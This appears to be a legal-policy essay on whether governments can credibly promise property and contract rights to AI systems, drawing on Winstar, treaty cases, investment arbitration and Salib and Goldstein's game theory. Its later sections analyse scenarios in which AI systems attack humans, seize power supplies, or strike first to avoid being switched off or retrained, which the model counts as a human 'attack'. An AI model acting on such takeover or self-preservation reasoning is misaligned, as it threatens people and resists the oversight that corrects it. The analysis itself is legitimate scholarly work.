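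Souter replied that a claim for damages equal to a tax would in substance be a claim for a refund. That answers the railway example, but Rehnquist was probably right that the line between compensation and exemption is hard to draw in less obvious cases.

Rehnquist's own approach was unfavourable to the thrifts. He thought the government might have promised favourable accounting only until the law changed, and that even this limited promise would have been worth something to a buyer. He also wanted to protect taxpayers from careless promises by the many officials who can sign government contracts.

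Justice Stephen Breyer joined Souter's opinion but wrote separately that he would mostly use ordinary contract rules to determine what the parties intended. For example, if the government sells surplus oil when both sides know that a pending environmental law might block the shipment, the circumstances may show that the government accepted that risk. Breyer pointed out that in most of the earlier cases the contract did not address the power in question, so it was unsurprising that the Court had demanded very clear evidence of a promise.

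Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for three justices, agreed with Rehnquist that the doctrine applied. He objected that Souter's category of insurance-like contracts would include nearly every contract, because most contracts amount to a promise to pay damages if one does not perform. But he thought the thrifts had met the doctrine's test. He reasoned that the government's reading would leave it having promised nothing, since it would have agreed to regulate in a certain way only for as long as it chose to.

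The government also relied on the express delegation doctrine, under which an official can give up a sovereign power only if the legislature has expressly authorised it. Souter answered that the regulators had given up no such power, and that they had clear authority to promise money. A 1978 statute let the FSLIC "guarantee" a thrift "against loss" when that thrift took over a failing one. An agency that wanted to make similar promises to AI systems would be much safer with a statute like that one.

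### Sovereign acts

The government's last defence was the sovereign acts doctrine, which protects it from liability when its own "public and general" acts prevent it from performing a contract. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man bought silk from the army, but the federal railway authority stopped freight shipments of silk, and the price fell before his order arrived. The Court refused him damages because the army was entitled to the same excuse a private seller would have had if a government embargo delayed a shipment.

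Souter gave two reasons for rejecting the defence in the thrifts' case before the U.S. Supreme Court. The first was that FIRREA was not a "public and general" act, because a substantial part of its effect was to release the government from its own contracts. Members of Congress had openly debated these contracts. Opponents complained that Congress was changing the rules in the middle of the game. Supporters replied that the regulators had made bad deals, and defeated two amendments that would have given the buyers some protection. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor did not join this part of Souter's opinion.

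O'Connor did join his second reason, that the defence fails even for a general law if the contract put the risk of legal change on the government. A party can escape a contract when an unexpected event makes it impossible to perform, but a change in the capital rules was not unexpected, because they had changed three times in 1982 alone.

Scalia thought the sovereign acts doctrine added little or nothing to the unmistakability doctrine. If a contract clearly committed the government to a course of regulation, the government could not use a change in its own regulation as an excuse.

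Rehnquist accepted the defence, but Ginsburg did not join that part of his opinion. He described FIRREA as a 372-page general reform that applied its capital rules to every thrift. Souter answered that Congress can hide the repudiation of a contract in a longer statute. Rehnquist is more persuasive when he criticises Souter's method, because a government's self-interest is hard to measure from speeches in Congress.

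### Counting the votes

The justices who ruled for the thrifts could not agree on why the government's defences failed.

| Proposition | Justices | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| The government broke its contracts and owes damages | Souter, Stevens, O'Connor, Breyer, Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas | 7 |
| The unmistakability doctrine does not apply to a promise to cover losses from a change in the law | Souter, Stevens, O'Connor, Breyer | 4 |
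| The doctrine applies, and the thrifts had an unmistakable promise | Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas | 3 |
| The doctrine applies, and the thrifts had not shown an unmistakable promise | Rehnquist, Ginsburg | 2 |
| FIRREA was not a "public and general" act | Souter, Stevens, Breyer | 3 |
| Even if it was, the contracts put the risk of legal change on the government | Souter, Stevens, O'Connor, Breyer | 4 |
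| The sovereign acts defence fails when a contract clearly rules it out | Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas | 3 |
| FIRREA was a "public and general" act, so the defence succeeds | Rehnquist | 1 |

The thrifts won, but five justices thought the unmistakability doctrine applied to their contracts. Anyone drafting a federal promise today should therefore try to satisfy the doctrine rather than rely on Souter's argument for avoiding it.

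### How far the decision reaches

Burch (1999), a lawyer at the federal agency that supervises national banks, argues in *Purchasing the Right to Govern* that the decision makes it too expensive for voters to change their minds. He thinks the Court created a new presumption that the government will pay whenever it changes a policy reflected in an agreement. He worries that people will use that presumption to claim damages over ordinary licences and permits. He also thinks that paying companies gives them a windfall, because they should have allowed for the risk of new policies from the start.

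Burch would instead apply the unmistakability doctrine only when the government acts as a sovereign, not when it acts as a buyer or employer. He also thinks an agency should need more than general authority before it can commit the Treasury to pay for Congress's later decisions. His worry about permits is reasonable, but the thrifts had more than permits, since they had negotiated individual agreements and taken on enormous debts in return.

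The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most contract claims against the United States, has not extended the decision as far as Burch feared. In *Yankee Atomic Electric Co. v. United States* (1997), a power company had bought uranium enrichment from the government at agreed prices. Congress later made power companies help pay to clean up the enrichment plants, and the company called this a retroactive price increase. The judges noted that five justices in *Winstar* would have applied the unmistakability doctrine to any kind of contract. They found no unmistakable promise to spare the company such a charge, and they regarded the charge as a general measure because it fell even on companies that had bought enriched uranium from someone else.

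The same court, however, held the government liable in *Centex Corp. v. United States* (2005). Investors had taken over failing thrifts in 1988 partly because of valuable tax deductions, which Congress withdrew retroactively in 1993. The court found that the government had broken its duty to deal in good faith, and it rejected the sovereign acts defence because the new law targeted the benefits of the government's own contracts. The defence succeeded in *Conner Brothers Construction v. Geren* (2008) because the army had shut a builder out of part of a base after the September 11, 2001 attacks for security reasons unrelated to the building contract.

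These cases suggest that an AI system would have a stronger claim against a law aimed at its agreement than against one that also affected many others. A special levy on AI systems that had signed federal agreements would resemble the law in *Centex*. A tax on every large data centre would be closer to the one in *Yankee Atomic*, and the system would probably have to pay it.

### Two clauses for a federal AI Property Act

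Suppose the drafters of a federal AI Property Act in 2027 are choosing between two clauses:

"This Act shall not be repealed."

"If this Act is repealed, the United States will pay the holder the market value of its assets."

Neither clause would be reliable if it appeared only in the Act. Courts presume that a statute is not a contract, so the Congress of 2031 could probably repeal the promise of payment along with the rest of the Act. The system might still have a claim under the Takings Clause if Congress seized its property, but it would have no contract to enforce. The drafters should therefore authorise an agency to sign agreements that contain the clause and to receive something valuable in return. Because of *Bowen*, they should not reserve a right to amend those agreements.

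Suppose an AI system signs such an agreement in 2027 and gives the federal government a flood-warning network in exchange. In 2031 Congress repeals the Act and transfers the AI system's $60 million in bonds and $40 million in hardware to the Treasury.

The first clause would not stop the repeal under any of the four opinions, and the system could at most win money. The thrifts themselves accepted that regulators could not bind Congress, and Scalia thought that a government cannot surrender its core powers.

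Scalia's opinion would probably help it the most. The words "shall not be repealed" are unmistakable, and he thought the rule against surrendering core powers did not apply to claims only for damages. Breyer might be more cautious, because he distrusted claims that a government had made a broad promise not to legislate. But he was willing to find a narrower promise not to destroy a right expressly granted by the contract without compensation. The flood-warning network would be good evidence that the parties intended a promise like that.

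Souter could treat the first clause like Holmes's promise of rain and order the government to pay for the repeal. But the 2031 law takes $100 million for the Treasury, and damages of $100 million would give it all back. That resembles a tax refund, so Souter might apply the unmistakability doctrine. The system would then have to show that a clause about repeal, which does not mention money, was clear enough.

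Rehnquist might accept that the wording was clear. But he would probably call the repeal a general act, because it would apply to every AI system, including those that had never signed an agreement, and the contract would then give the system nothing.

The second clause is much safer. It is openly the kind of insurance Souter described, and Breyer would not have to infer anything from the circumstances. The promise to pay is explicit enough for Scalia. Even Rehnquist accepted, citing *Lynch*, that Congress breaks a contract when it repeals a law that obliges the government to pay money under it. The words "market value" also reduce the problem in *Perry*, because the price of a bond does not depend on what its present owner may do with it.

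The clause would still need two fixes. As written, it would entitle the system to $100 million even if Congress repealed the Act and let the system keep all its assets, so it should cover only assets that the system loses. It also applies only to repeal, so it would not cover a 95 percent tax, and under *Merrion* a court would not infer a promise about tax from the clause's silence.

Burch's concern about the cost to later voters has less force here than it did for the thrifts, because the Treasury would receive bonds and hardware worth about as much as the $100 million it paid out. If the government also promised to cover the system's future earnings, the system would have more reason to keep trading with humans, but the voters of 2031 could face a very large bill for ending a policy they never chose.

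## The view that only law outside the legislature can bind it

Even if a federal agreement promises an AI system market value on repeal, Congress keeps control of the payment. As Brandeis warned in *Lynch*, it could withdraw its consent to be sued and leave the system with a debt that no court would enforce. This suggests the more sceptical view that a legislature is bound only by a constitution it cannot amend alone, or by an obligation that it owes to other states or that foreign tribunals enforce. The earlier cases support this view fairly well. South Africa's Coloured voters won in 1952 because of a British statute, and the Port Authority's bondholders won because of the US Constitution.

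A constitutional guarantee lasts only until enough people want to amend it. After India became independent in 1947, its government persuaded hundreds of princes to merge their territories into the new country in return for annual tax-free payments, which the Constitution of 1950 guaranteed. In September 1970 Indira Gandhi's government tried to abolish the payments by constitutional amendment, but the amendment fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the upper house. The President then withdrew recognition from all the princes, which would have ended the payments anyway, and the Supreme Court held this unconstitutional. Gandhi called an early election, won a large majority and passed the amendment in December 1971. The guarantee had blocked two attempts to end the payments, so it protected the princes better than an ordinary statute would have. But the princes were a small, rich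 group with few defenders, and AI systems that each own $100 million might be in a similar position.

### Treaties and later statutes

A treaty is an agreement between states, so a legislature cannot repeal the other state's rights under it. But the legislature can often stop its own courts from enforcing those rights.

In the *Head Money Cases* (1884), shipping companies objected to a federal tax of 50 cents on each immigrant they brought to the US, partly because they thought it violated treaties. The US Supreme Court held that Congress can pass a statute that overrides an earlier treaty in American courts. Justice Samuel Miller wrote that the enforcement of a treaty depends on the "interest and the honor" of the governments that made it.

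In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), New York importers challenged the duty on sugar from the Dominican Republic. Under a treaty, Dominican goods could not be charged higher duties than similar goods from elsewhere, and the United States had begun admitting Hawaiian sugar duty-free. The Court doubted that the treaty covered Hawaii's special deal, but added that when a treaty and a statute conflict, judges must apply the later one, and that the Dominican government could take any complaint to the President.

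The international obligation remains in force even when domestic courts ignore it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. The other state can protest or retaliate, and it can go to an international court if both states have accepted that court's jurisdiction. The importers could not do any of these things themselves.

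Native American nations had treaties with the United States but no foreign government to back them. In the Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867, the United States promised the Kiowa and Comanche that no sale of their reservation would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. In 1892 federal commissioners collected signatures for a sale. The tribes said the commissioners had used fraud and had still not reached three-quarters. Congress nonetheless passed a law in 1900 that changed the terms of the sale, gave each tribal member a plot and opened more than two million acres to settlers. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop it.

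In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled against Lone Wolf without dissent. Justice Edward White wrote that Congress could override treaties with tribes, that it had full authority over their property, and that judges had to presume it had acted in "perfect good faith". He treated the complaints about fraud as a matter for Congress, where the tribes had almost no influence.

Later decisions have softened this. In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the Court refused to let a presumption that Congress had acted in good faith defeat a claim for just compensation. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), it held 5–4 that the Creek reservation in eastern Oklahoma still existed for purposes of federal criminal law because Congress had never clearly abolished it. Justice Gorsuch accepted that Congress could break its promise to the Creek, provided it said so.

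*Lone Wolf* is probably the most worrying precedent here for AI systems. The Kiowa and Comanche had a written promise that covered a specific piece of land and included a special voting procedure, and they had given up other territory in return. A registered AI system might have an equally good promise but even less political support.

### Settled migrants in Britain

A recent British proposal shows what a treaty can add when a powerful party backs it. Indefinite leave to remain lets foreign nationals live in Britain without a time limit, usually after five years of lawful residence. In September 2025 Reform UK promised to abolish it, even for people who already held it. Holders would have to apply for five-year visas with a higher salary requirement. Many had bought homes and raised children relying on the status, but under parliamentary sovereignty a new Act could remove it.

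Reform made an exception for EU citizens with settled status, which gives people who had moved to Britain before the end of 2020 much the same right to stay. Their status rests on Britain's Withdrawal Agreement with the EU. Reform also wanted to cut their welfare benefits, but it proposed to negotiate that with the EU.

The Withdrawal Agreement has unusually strong enforcement. British courts can refer questions about citizens' rights to the EU's Court of Justice in cases that begin before 2029. An arbitration panel can order Britain to pay a penalty, and if Britain still does not comply, the EU can suspend some of its obligations under other agreements, including those on trade. In December 2022 Britain's own High Court held that, under the Agreement, the Home Office could not end the residence rights of people with temporary "pre-settled" status merely because they had failed to apply again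 within five years. A similar ruling would help an AI system that missed a deadline to renew its registration.

Parliament could override the Withdrawal Agreement too. In 2020 a minister admitted that a government bill would break international law in a "specific and limited way". The EU began legal proceedings. In December the two sides reached a deal on Northern Ireland, and the government then dropped the offending clauses.

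Suppose an Indian nurse and an Italian nurse both moved to Leeds in 2015 and have worked on the same ward since. Under Reform's plan the Indian nurse would lose her permanent status and the Italian nurse would keep hers, because the EU could retaliate on the Italian nurse's behalf. Britain has made no agreement with India comparable to the one it has with the EU.

### Stabilization clauses and Peru's contract-laws

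Oil and mining companies face a similar problem, since they spend heavily on wells and mines they cannot move. Many ask the host government for a stabilization clause, a contract term that freezes the applicable law or promises compensation if it changes. The contract usually sends disputes to arbitrators outside the country, because the host's courts would have to apply any new statute.

Arbitrators have disagreed about how much these clauses achieve. Libya nationalised the concessions of two American oil companies in 1973 and 1974, although the contracts barred changes to the companies' rights without their consent. In *Texaco v. Libya* (1977), the sole arbitrator held that these clauses bound Libya and ordered it to perform the contracts. Libya kept the oilfields but later settled by supplying the companies with $152 million of crude oil.

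In 1948, Kuwait promised the oil company Aminoil that it would not annul a 60-year concession by legislation. It ended the concession in 1977, with about 30 years left. In *Kuwait v. Aminoil* (1982), most of the tribunal held that the clause did not rule out nationalisation with compensation. They thought that a state could perhaps give up its power to nationalise, but only in express terms and for a fairly limited time. Aminoil received about $180 million. This reasoning resembles the American unmistakability doctrine, so an AI system that took its dispute abroad would still need a very precisely drafted promise.

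Peru went further and put the protection in its constitution. Article 62 of the 1993 Constitution lets the state give guarantees through "contract-laws", which legislation cannot modify. Investors who commit enough money can sign agreements that typically fix their income tax and certain other rules for ten years or more. Because the constitution authorises these promises, a Peruvian government can give one investor a protection that neither the British Parliament nor the US Congress could create by ordinary statute.

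The article does not fully protect the promises from politicians. Under the 1993 rules, Peru's Congress could amend the constitution without a referendum if more than two-thirds of its members voted for the change in two successive sessions. Investors with access to international arbitration also have that protection.

Arbitration over these agreements has had mixed results. The American company Duke Energy invested in a Peruvian power company, and Peru promised it stable taxes. The tax authority later challenged how the company had used a law on mergers. In *Duke Energy v. Peru* (2008), a majority of the tribunal found that this challenge broke the promise, even though Congress had not changed the law, and awarded about $18.4 million.

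The mining company Freeport-McMoRan was less successful. Its Cerro Verde copper mine had a stability agreement that ran until the end of 2013, but Peru charged royalties on ore from a processing plant that opened in 2006. Freeport argued that the agreement covered the whole mine. In 2024 most of the tribunal sided with Peru, finding that the agreement covered only the investment project the company had signed it for and not the new plant.

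An AI system's property would probably raise many disputes like Freeport's. If a contract-law protected $40 million of computing hardware in 2027 and the system replaced half of it in 2029, the state could argue that the new machines were a different investment.

### Spain's renewable energy awards

Spain is a large test of whether external law can hold a government to a promise. In 2007 it issued a decree that set guaranteed payments for renewable electricity to attract investment, and it repealed the decree in 2013 and 2014, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. Spain had also joined the Energy Charter Treaty, under which it consented in advance to arbitration with investors from other member countries.

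*Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (Silván and Manzanedo, 2025) reports that Spanish courts dismissed investors' claims entirely in virtually all cases. Foreign investors could use the treaty instead, and they brought more than 50 claims for over €10 billion, according to Chambers' *Investor–State Arbitration 2025* (2025). Spain defended the cuts as necessary, proportionate and in the public interest. It had lost 27 of 52 cases, according to *2025 Arbitration Year In Review* (Gómez, Mateo Pavía and Aránguez, 2026).

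Winning an award has rarely led to payment. In June 2025 Spain paid about €32 million on an award to the Japanese company JGC, which Gómez and colleagues describe as the first time Spain had complied. In October 2026 the affected companies counted 27 unpaid awards worth about €1.75 billion, according to Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026). With interest and legal costs, the total is €2.367 billion, according to Sánchez de la Cruz (2026) in *La UE tumba la excusa de Sánchez para seguir impagando los laudos*, an article sharply critical of the Spanish government. The JGC payment is less than 2 percent of either figure.

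Spain can afford to pay, but its main defence is EU law. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that investors from one EU country cannot use this kind of arbitration against another, and in March 2025 the European Commission decided that a €101 million award amounted to illegal state aid. Chambers notes that a Swedish appeal court has also declared one of the awards invalid. JGC came from outside the EU, so the Commission's objection did not apply to it.

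That defence may weaken. On 19 November 2026 Athanasios Rantos, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, gave his opinion in a similar case about Romania. Sánchez de la Cruz reports that Rantos distinguished between giving a company an advantage and repairing harm the state had caused it, and proposed annulling the Commission's finding of state aid. The judges have not yet ruled and do not have to follow him.

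Courts outside the EU have mostly sided with the investors. In August 2025 an Australian court upheld four awards worth about €470 million. In 2026 the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that Spain could not use state immunity to stop investors from registering awards made under the ICSID Convention, the main treaty on investment arbitration (A&O Shearman, *No shield for sovereigns*).

In the United States, the Supreme Court refused on 29 June 2026 to hear Spain's challenge to American courts' jurisdiction (Mealey's, *High Court Denies Spain's Petition For Review Of Intra-EU Arbitration Cases*, 2026). In August a judge let two European investors begin attaching Spanish assets to collect more than $156 million (Mealey's, *Investor Can Enforce Award Worth More Than $156M Against Spain, Judge Says*, 2026). Four more American judgments followed, and by October the enforceable debt had reached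 about €935 million (Economía Digital, *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU por el conflicto*, 2026). Spain intends to keep contesting enforcement (Law360, *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases*).

Even a creditor with a judgment has to find assets it can lawfully seize. Blasket, an American fund that buys awards from investors, had frozen €75 million in fees that the air-traffic organisation Eurocontrol owed to Enaire, Spain's public air-navigation company. A Belgian court lifted the freeze in October 2026, according to *La justicia belga da la razón a España por el impago* (Ponce de León, 2026).

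Spain left the Energy Charter Treaty in April 2025, but the treaty's sunset clause protects investments made before it left for another 20 years, until 2045. No American or British statute can protect itself from repeal so effectively. A treaty on AI property could include a similar clause, although it would not protect anything an AI system acquired after the state left.

The Spanish cases partly support the sceptical view, because foreign tribunals found Spain liable when its own courts mostly did not. But the tribunals awarded money rather than restoring the old payments, and most of the winners have not yet been paid. Even the payment on JGC's award came about 12 years after Spain began repealing the decree. On that timetable, an AI system that lost $100 million in 2031 would get it back with interest in about 2043, which would be little use if the system had needed its hardware to keep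 running.

### Who could invoke a treaty for an AI system

An AI system would first need a treaty that covered it. Investment treaties mostly protect nationals and companies of the other member countries. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, covers citizens and permanent residents of a member country and any "company or other organization" formed under its law. An AI system that registers under an AI Property Act is not a citizen, and arbitrators might doubt that a single computer program is an organisation. A state could give registered systems the legal form of a company, which would help if the treaty's definition is broad enough.

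The system would also have to be foreign. The US government's brief in the Spanish litigation, summarised in Transnational Dispute Management's *Kingdom of Spain v Blasket Renewable Investments LLC et al* (2026), describes Spain's consent as covering disputes with investors from other signatory states. If the UK Parliament passed the AI Property Act and later confiscated the property of a system registered in London, that system would have no treaty claim, just as a Spanish investor would have none against Spain. A system registered in Canada with assets in London might have a claim if Canada and Britain had a suitable treaty. A foreign company that held the assets could bring a more conventional claim, but the treaty would protect the company's rights, not the system's.

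An AI system could sell its award so that it still got money if a later statute abolished its legal status before the state paid. JGC, for example, sold its award to Blasket. But Gómez and colleagues report that an English judge ruled in late 2025 that investors cannot transfer their rights under ICSID awards, and that the ruling was open to appeal. If the ruling stands, a buyer would pay less for the award because it could not collect in England.

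States could also promise one another by treaty to respect AI property. If the United States and Britain signed such a treaty in 2027 and Congress confiscated the property in 2031, American courts would probably follow *Whitney* and apply the new statute. Britain could still complain, and might if British companies traded heavily with the AI systems. But if the British government had also begun to regret AI property, it might not object, or might even copy the confiscation.

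If Congress seized $100 million from AI systems and Britain responded by seizing $100 million from systems registered in America, other AI systems would bear the cost and Congress would have little reason to reverse itself. A treaty modelled on the Withdrawal Agreement would work better, because it would let Britain respond with trade measures that hurt American voters and companies. The British government would still have to be willing to start a trade dispute with the United States over AI systems' property.

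## The view that a promise lasts only while repeal does not pay

If Britain threatened trade measures over AI property, Congress would have to decide whether $100 million was worth a trade dispute. Governments may treat all their promises in much this way. On this view, a legislature keeps an earlier promise when the consequences of breaking it would be too damaging, and a legal form matters mainly because it adds to those consequences.

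### Policies that create their own defenders

Congress could repeal Social Security by an ordinary vote, but the programme has lasted since 1935. Before then, older Americans were not a powerful political group. The payments gave them something to defend and the resources to organise, and politicians learned to leave the programme alone. Franklin Roosevelt intended this, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it.

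Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, use the term "functional entrenchment" for a policy that becomes hard to repeal because of the politics it creates, even though no rule restricts repeal. A government can achieve this by strengthening the policy's supporters or weakening its opponents. It can also change who belongs to the political community, or move decisions to a body that favours the policy. Protective tariffs, for instance, create industries that depend on them and will fight to keep them. Free-trade agreements move wealth towards exporters, who then defend the agreements. Levinson and Sachs doubt that courts and scholars have a good reason to condemn a clause requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal while tolerating these methods.

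An AI Property Act could gain human defenders too. Drug companies that bought vaccine designs from AI systems would lose business if a legislature repealed it, and so would firms that rented out computing hardware. The companies that build AI systems may have less reason to defend the act, because they may see little point in building a system that keeps its own wages. The podcast host Daniel Filan raised this problem in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) and again in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, recorded in 2026. Assadi suggested that the law could make such systems worth building by giving the developer a partial share in each one, like equity in a company. That share would also give some very rich companies a reason to lobby against repeal.

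The comparison with Social Security is limited because retired Americans vote. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, had paid Social Security taxes for about 19 years when he began drawing a pension of $55.60 a month in 1955. The next year the government deported him for having been a communist in the 1930s and stopped his pension under a 1954 law. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld the pension cutoff by five votes to four, reasoning that workers have no accrued property right in their benefits. The decision did not make the programme any less safe for retired voters. An AI system would be as vulnerable as Nestor unless enough humans stood to lose money along with it.

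Levinson and Sachs extend their argument to contracts. They suggest that if a court can award only damages, the only barrier to breaking a government contract is the political consequences of paying. They add that one could say the same of any legal prohibition, since officials willing to accept the consequences could ignore a court. This overstates how ordinary government works. New Jersey, for example, accepted its defeat by the Port Authority's bondholders, although Spain has mostly refused to pay its investors.

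### Why a promise not to harm AI systems is hard to believe

Salib and Goldstein accept that humans can abandon rights they have granted, so they ask which rights humans would want to keep honouring. They model humans and AI systems as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. Switching a system off or retraining it counts as a human attack. The numbers below are illustrative, and only their ranking matters.

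| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems leave humans alone** | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans leave AI systems alone, the systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If humans attack, the systems get 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for the systems either way, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000.

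In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans promise not to delete AI systems but still make them work almost entirely for human purposes. A system that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500, and humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. Obeying is better for the system than fighting, so peace is possible. But humans could take back the 1,500 by withdrawing the protection, and a system that expected this would attack first. A more generous promise is even harder to believe, because humans give up more to keep it.

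This kind of peace is also fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no level of protection works. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to stop the systems from fighting, which would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the systems alone. But if humans left the systems alone, the systems would do better by attacking.

### Why trade might be different

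Contracts can make both sides better off. In Salib and Goldstein's simplest example, a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer. If the buyer pays 3, each side ends up with 3. After 1,667 such exchanges, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful attack. Humans would then honour the rights so that they could keep trading for things they want, such as new vaccines.

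In August 2025 a reader of *Beyond Control*, an online essay that makes a similar case for AI rights, asked why humans would not disregard contract and property rights too. Salib and Goldstein answer that humans would lose future trade. This is a good answer for contracts not yet signed, but a weaker one for property. If the legislature of 2031 lets an AI system keep the $100 million it already owns, that costs humans money, just as a promise not to delete the system does, and only the prospect of later trade makes restraint worthwhile.

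The model makes that prospect look more powerful than it would be. A player who attacks in the model ends up with a total of 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. A real legislature that confiscated property in 2031 would keep the benefit of vaccines that humans had bought in 2028, so it would compare its gains from confiscation only with those from future trade. Salib and Goldstein also ignore discounting, which is people's tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would raise the number of exchanges needed. They add that cooperation is stable only if the number of exchanges is not fixed in advance.

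Elections make the future less certain. If each four-year election carried a one-in-five chance of repeal, trade would last 20 years on average. The two sides would need about 84 exchanges a year to expect 1,667 in total. A whole economy could easily manage that, but a system that sells one flood-warning network every few years could not.

The model also treats humans as a single player, but the legislative majority of 2031 may be out of office by 2035. Suppose trade with AI systems brings a state's residents $8 million a year, and seizing $100 million would end that trade. The seizure would cost residents $32 million in lost trade over a four-year term and $160 million over 20 years. A government that cared only about the next election would seize the money unless the people earning the $8 million put enough pressure on it.

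### If human labour stops being worth buying

Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. AI systems might buy land or energy from humans for a while, but Salib and Goldstein think lasting peace depends on human labour, which they argue could keep its value even after AI systems became better than humans at every task.

Their reason is comparative advantage. Alice, a lawyer, bills clients $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI system with the goal of discovering prime numbers might hire humans to maintain its servers. It could do the maintenance more efficiently with robots, but controlling them would take computing power away from the search for primes.

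The argument depends on which resource is scarce. An AI system short of chips could gain by hiring humans to maintain its servers, because humans can live without advanced chips. But a system short of energy would do better to maintain the servers itself, because humans need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

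If AI systems no longer wanted anything that humans could sell, the legislature would also lose its economic reason to keep its promise. The systems would stop selling vaccines to humans, so humans would lose no trade through repeal. The main reason left for keeping the promise might be fear of what the systems would do if humans broke it.

### Law as a signal

If governments keep promises because doing so serves their interests, why pass an AI Property Act? Salib and Goldstein consider two forms of this objection. Realist scholars of international relations think that countries obey international law only when it suits them. Robert Ellickson's *Order Without Law* (1991) argues that neighbours in close-knit communities settle disputes mostly through informal norms.

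Salib and Goldstein reply that AI companies, police and judges work within a functioning legal system. A judge is unlikely to go against written law and enforce an AI system's contract for game-theoretic reasons. Informal norms also work best among people who deal with each other repeatedly, and an economy that included AI systems would involve huge numbers of strangers.

They think law could help even if it did not change what either side stood to gain. Once long-run trade is worth more than an attack, the game has two stable outcomes. Each side wants to trade if it expects the other to trade, and to attack if it expects an attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and who go after hares if they doubt each other. By passing a statute that grants AI systems private law rights, a legislature would show those systems that humans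 were aiming for trade.

How much an AI system needs this reassurance depends on how much trade it expects. Let *V* be the total value of trade to the system and *q* the chance that humans will trade instead of attacking. Trading is then worth *qV* on average, and attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*). The system should trade if *q* is greater than 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000), which gives these results:

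| Exchanges expected | Value to the system | Confidence in humans that it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |

No statute could make a system 99.9 percent sure of what humans will do. But if the system expected 2,000 exchanges, a statute that raised its confidence from 40 to 60 percent would change its decision. Salib and Goldstein think the large gains from trade make cooperation the natural choice. Their numbers support this once the two sides expect more than about 2,000 exchanges.

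The timing of the grant may also matter. Salib and Goldstein favour granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak enough for humans to control. Humans could still make these systems work without pay at that point, so they would probably be giving up something valuable, and the grant would be better evidence of their intentions than words alone. By contrast, a legislature gives up almost nothing by writing "This Act shall not be repealed."

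However, even an expensive gesture in 2027 is mainly evidence about the people then in power. An AI system would learn more from seeing several governments with different politics honour its contracts. Salib and Goldstein expect repeated trade to build trust, but a newly registered system would have to make its first decisions without that record.

### Assadi's argument from insecure owners

Guive Assadi's argument does not depend on human labour remaining valuable. If the other states seized Alaska's wealth, owners elsewhere would wonder whether their own would be taken next. They would have less reason to work or invest, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy.

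On AXRP, Assadi supported this with the Bolsheviks' confiscations after 1917. Industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. War caused some of that collapse, and the Bolsheviks threatened almost everyone's property at once. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a law that takes property from one small group.

Assadi uses the argument mainly to explain why AI systems would leave human property alone. Filan objected that AI systems could rob humans who no longer produced anything, and that this would not alarm the systems that still did useful work. Assadi replied that those systems would eventually become obsolete too. A system that expects to live off its savings has reason to oppose a rule that lets others rob the unproductive. The most advanced systems might not fear obsolescence, but weaker systems might refuse to work for them at the same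 wages if savings were no longer safe.

Filan also pointed out that humans kill pigs without worrying that they are setting a bad example for future AI. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about how AI might treat them, whereas AI systems will know that newer ones are coming. He also argued that humans do not trade with animals because animals cannot understand an offer, while humans and AI systems both can.

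To protect an AI Property Act from repeal, the argument has to work in the other direction, where it is much weaker. An ageing AI system might reasonably fear being next when other AI systems lose their property, but a human homeowner lacks that reason for fear because they will not become an AI system. Filan noted that people in other states are in much the same position as Alaskans, a similarity that humans and AI systems lack. A law that took property only from registered AI systems would worry their lenders and perhaps companies that AI systems manage, but most human owners could ignore it.

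California's treatment of Japanese immigrants suggests that people often ignore such laws. In 1913 the state barred immigrants ineligible for citizenship, most of them Asian, from buying farmland. In 1920 voters extended the ban to leases by about three to one, and in 1923 the Supreme Court upheld the restrictions. Other landowners could see that the law was not aimed at them, and California's economy boomed through the rest of the decade.

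Other AI systems would still notice a confiscation. They might demand payment in advance, move their business abroad or stop dealing with that government's citizens. The legislature would then lose trade, which is the reason for restraint that Salib and Goldstein give, and that reason would weaken as human labour lost its value.

### Taxes on owners who cannot vote

A legislature that did not want to confiscate AI property openly could tax it. Salib and Goldstein's reply, that governments rarely impose ruinous taxes on foreign companies or non-citizen immigrants, is reasonable but somewhat optimistic. A foreign company can build its next factory elsewhere, and it often has a government that will complain on its behalf, which an AI system might lack. An AI system might move abroad more easily than a factory, but its hardware would stay behind, and Salib and Goldstein would not give it a right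 to copy itself freely. California's land laws show that a state can single out immigrants when enough voters want it to.

Still, Salib and Goldstein are probably right that a 95 percent tax would be unusual. Gradual increases are more likely, and they are harder to resist because no single increase removes the reason to trade.

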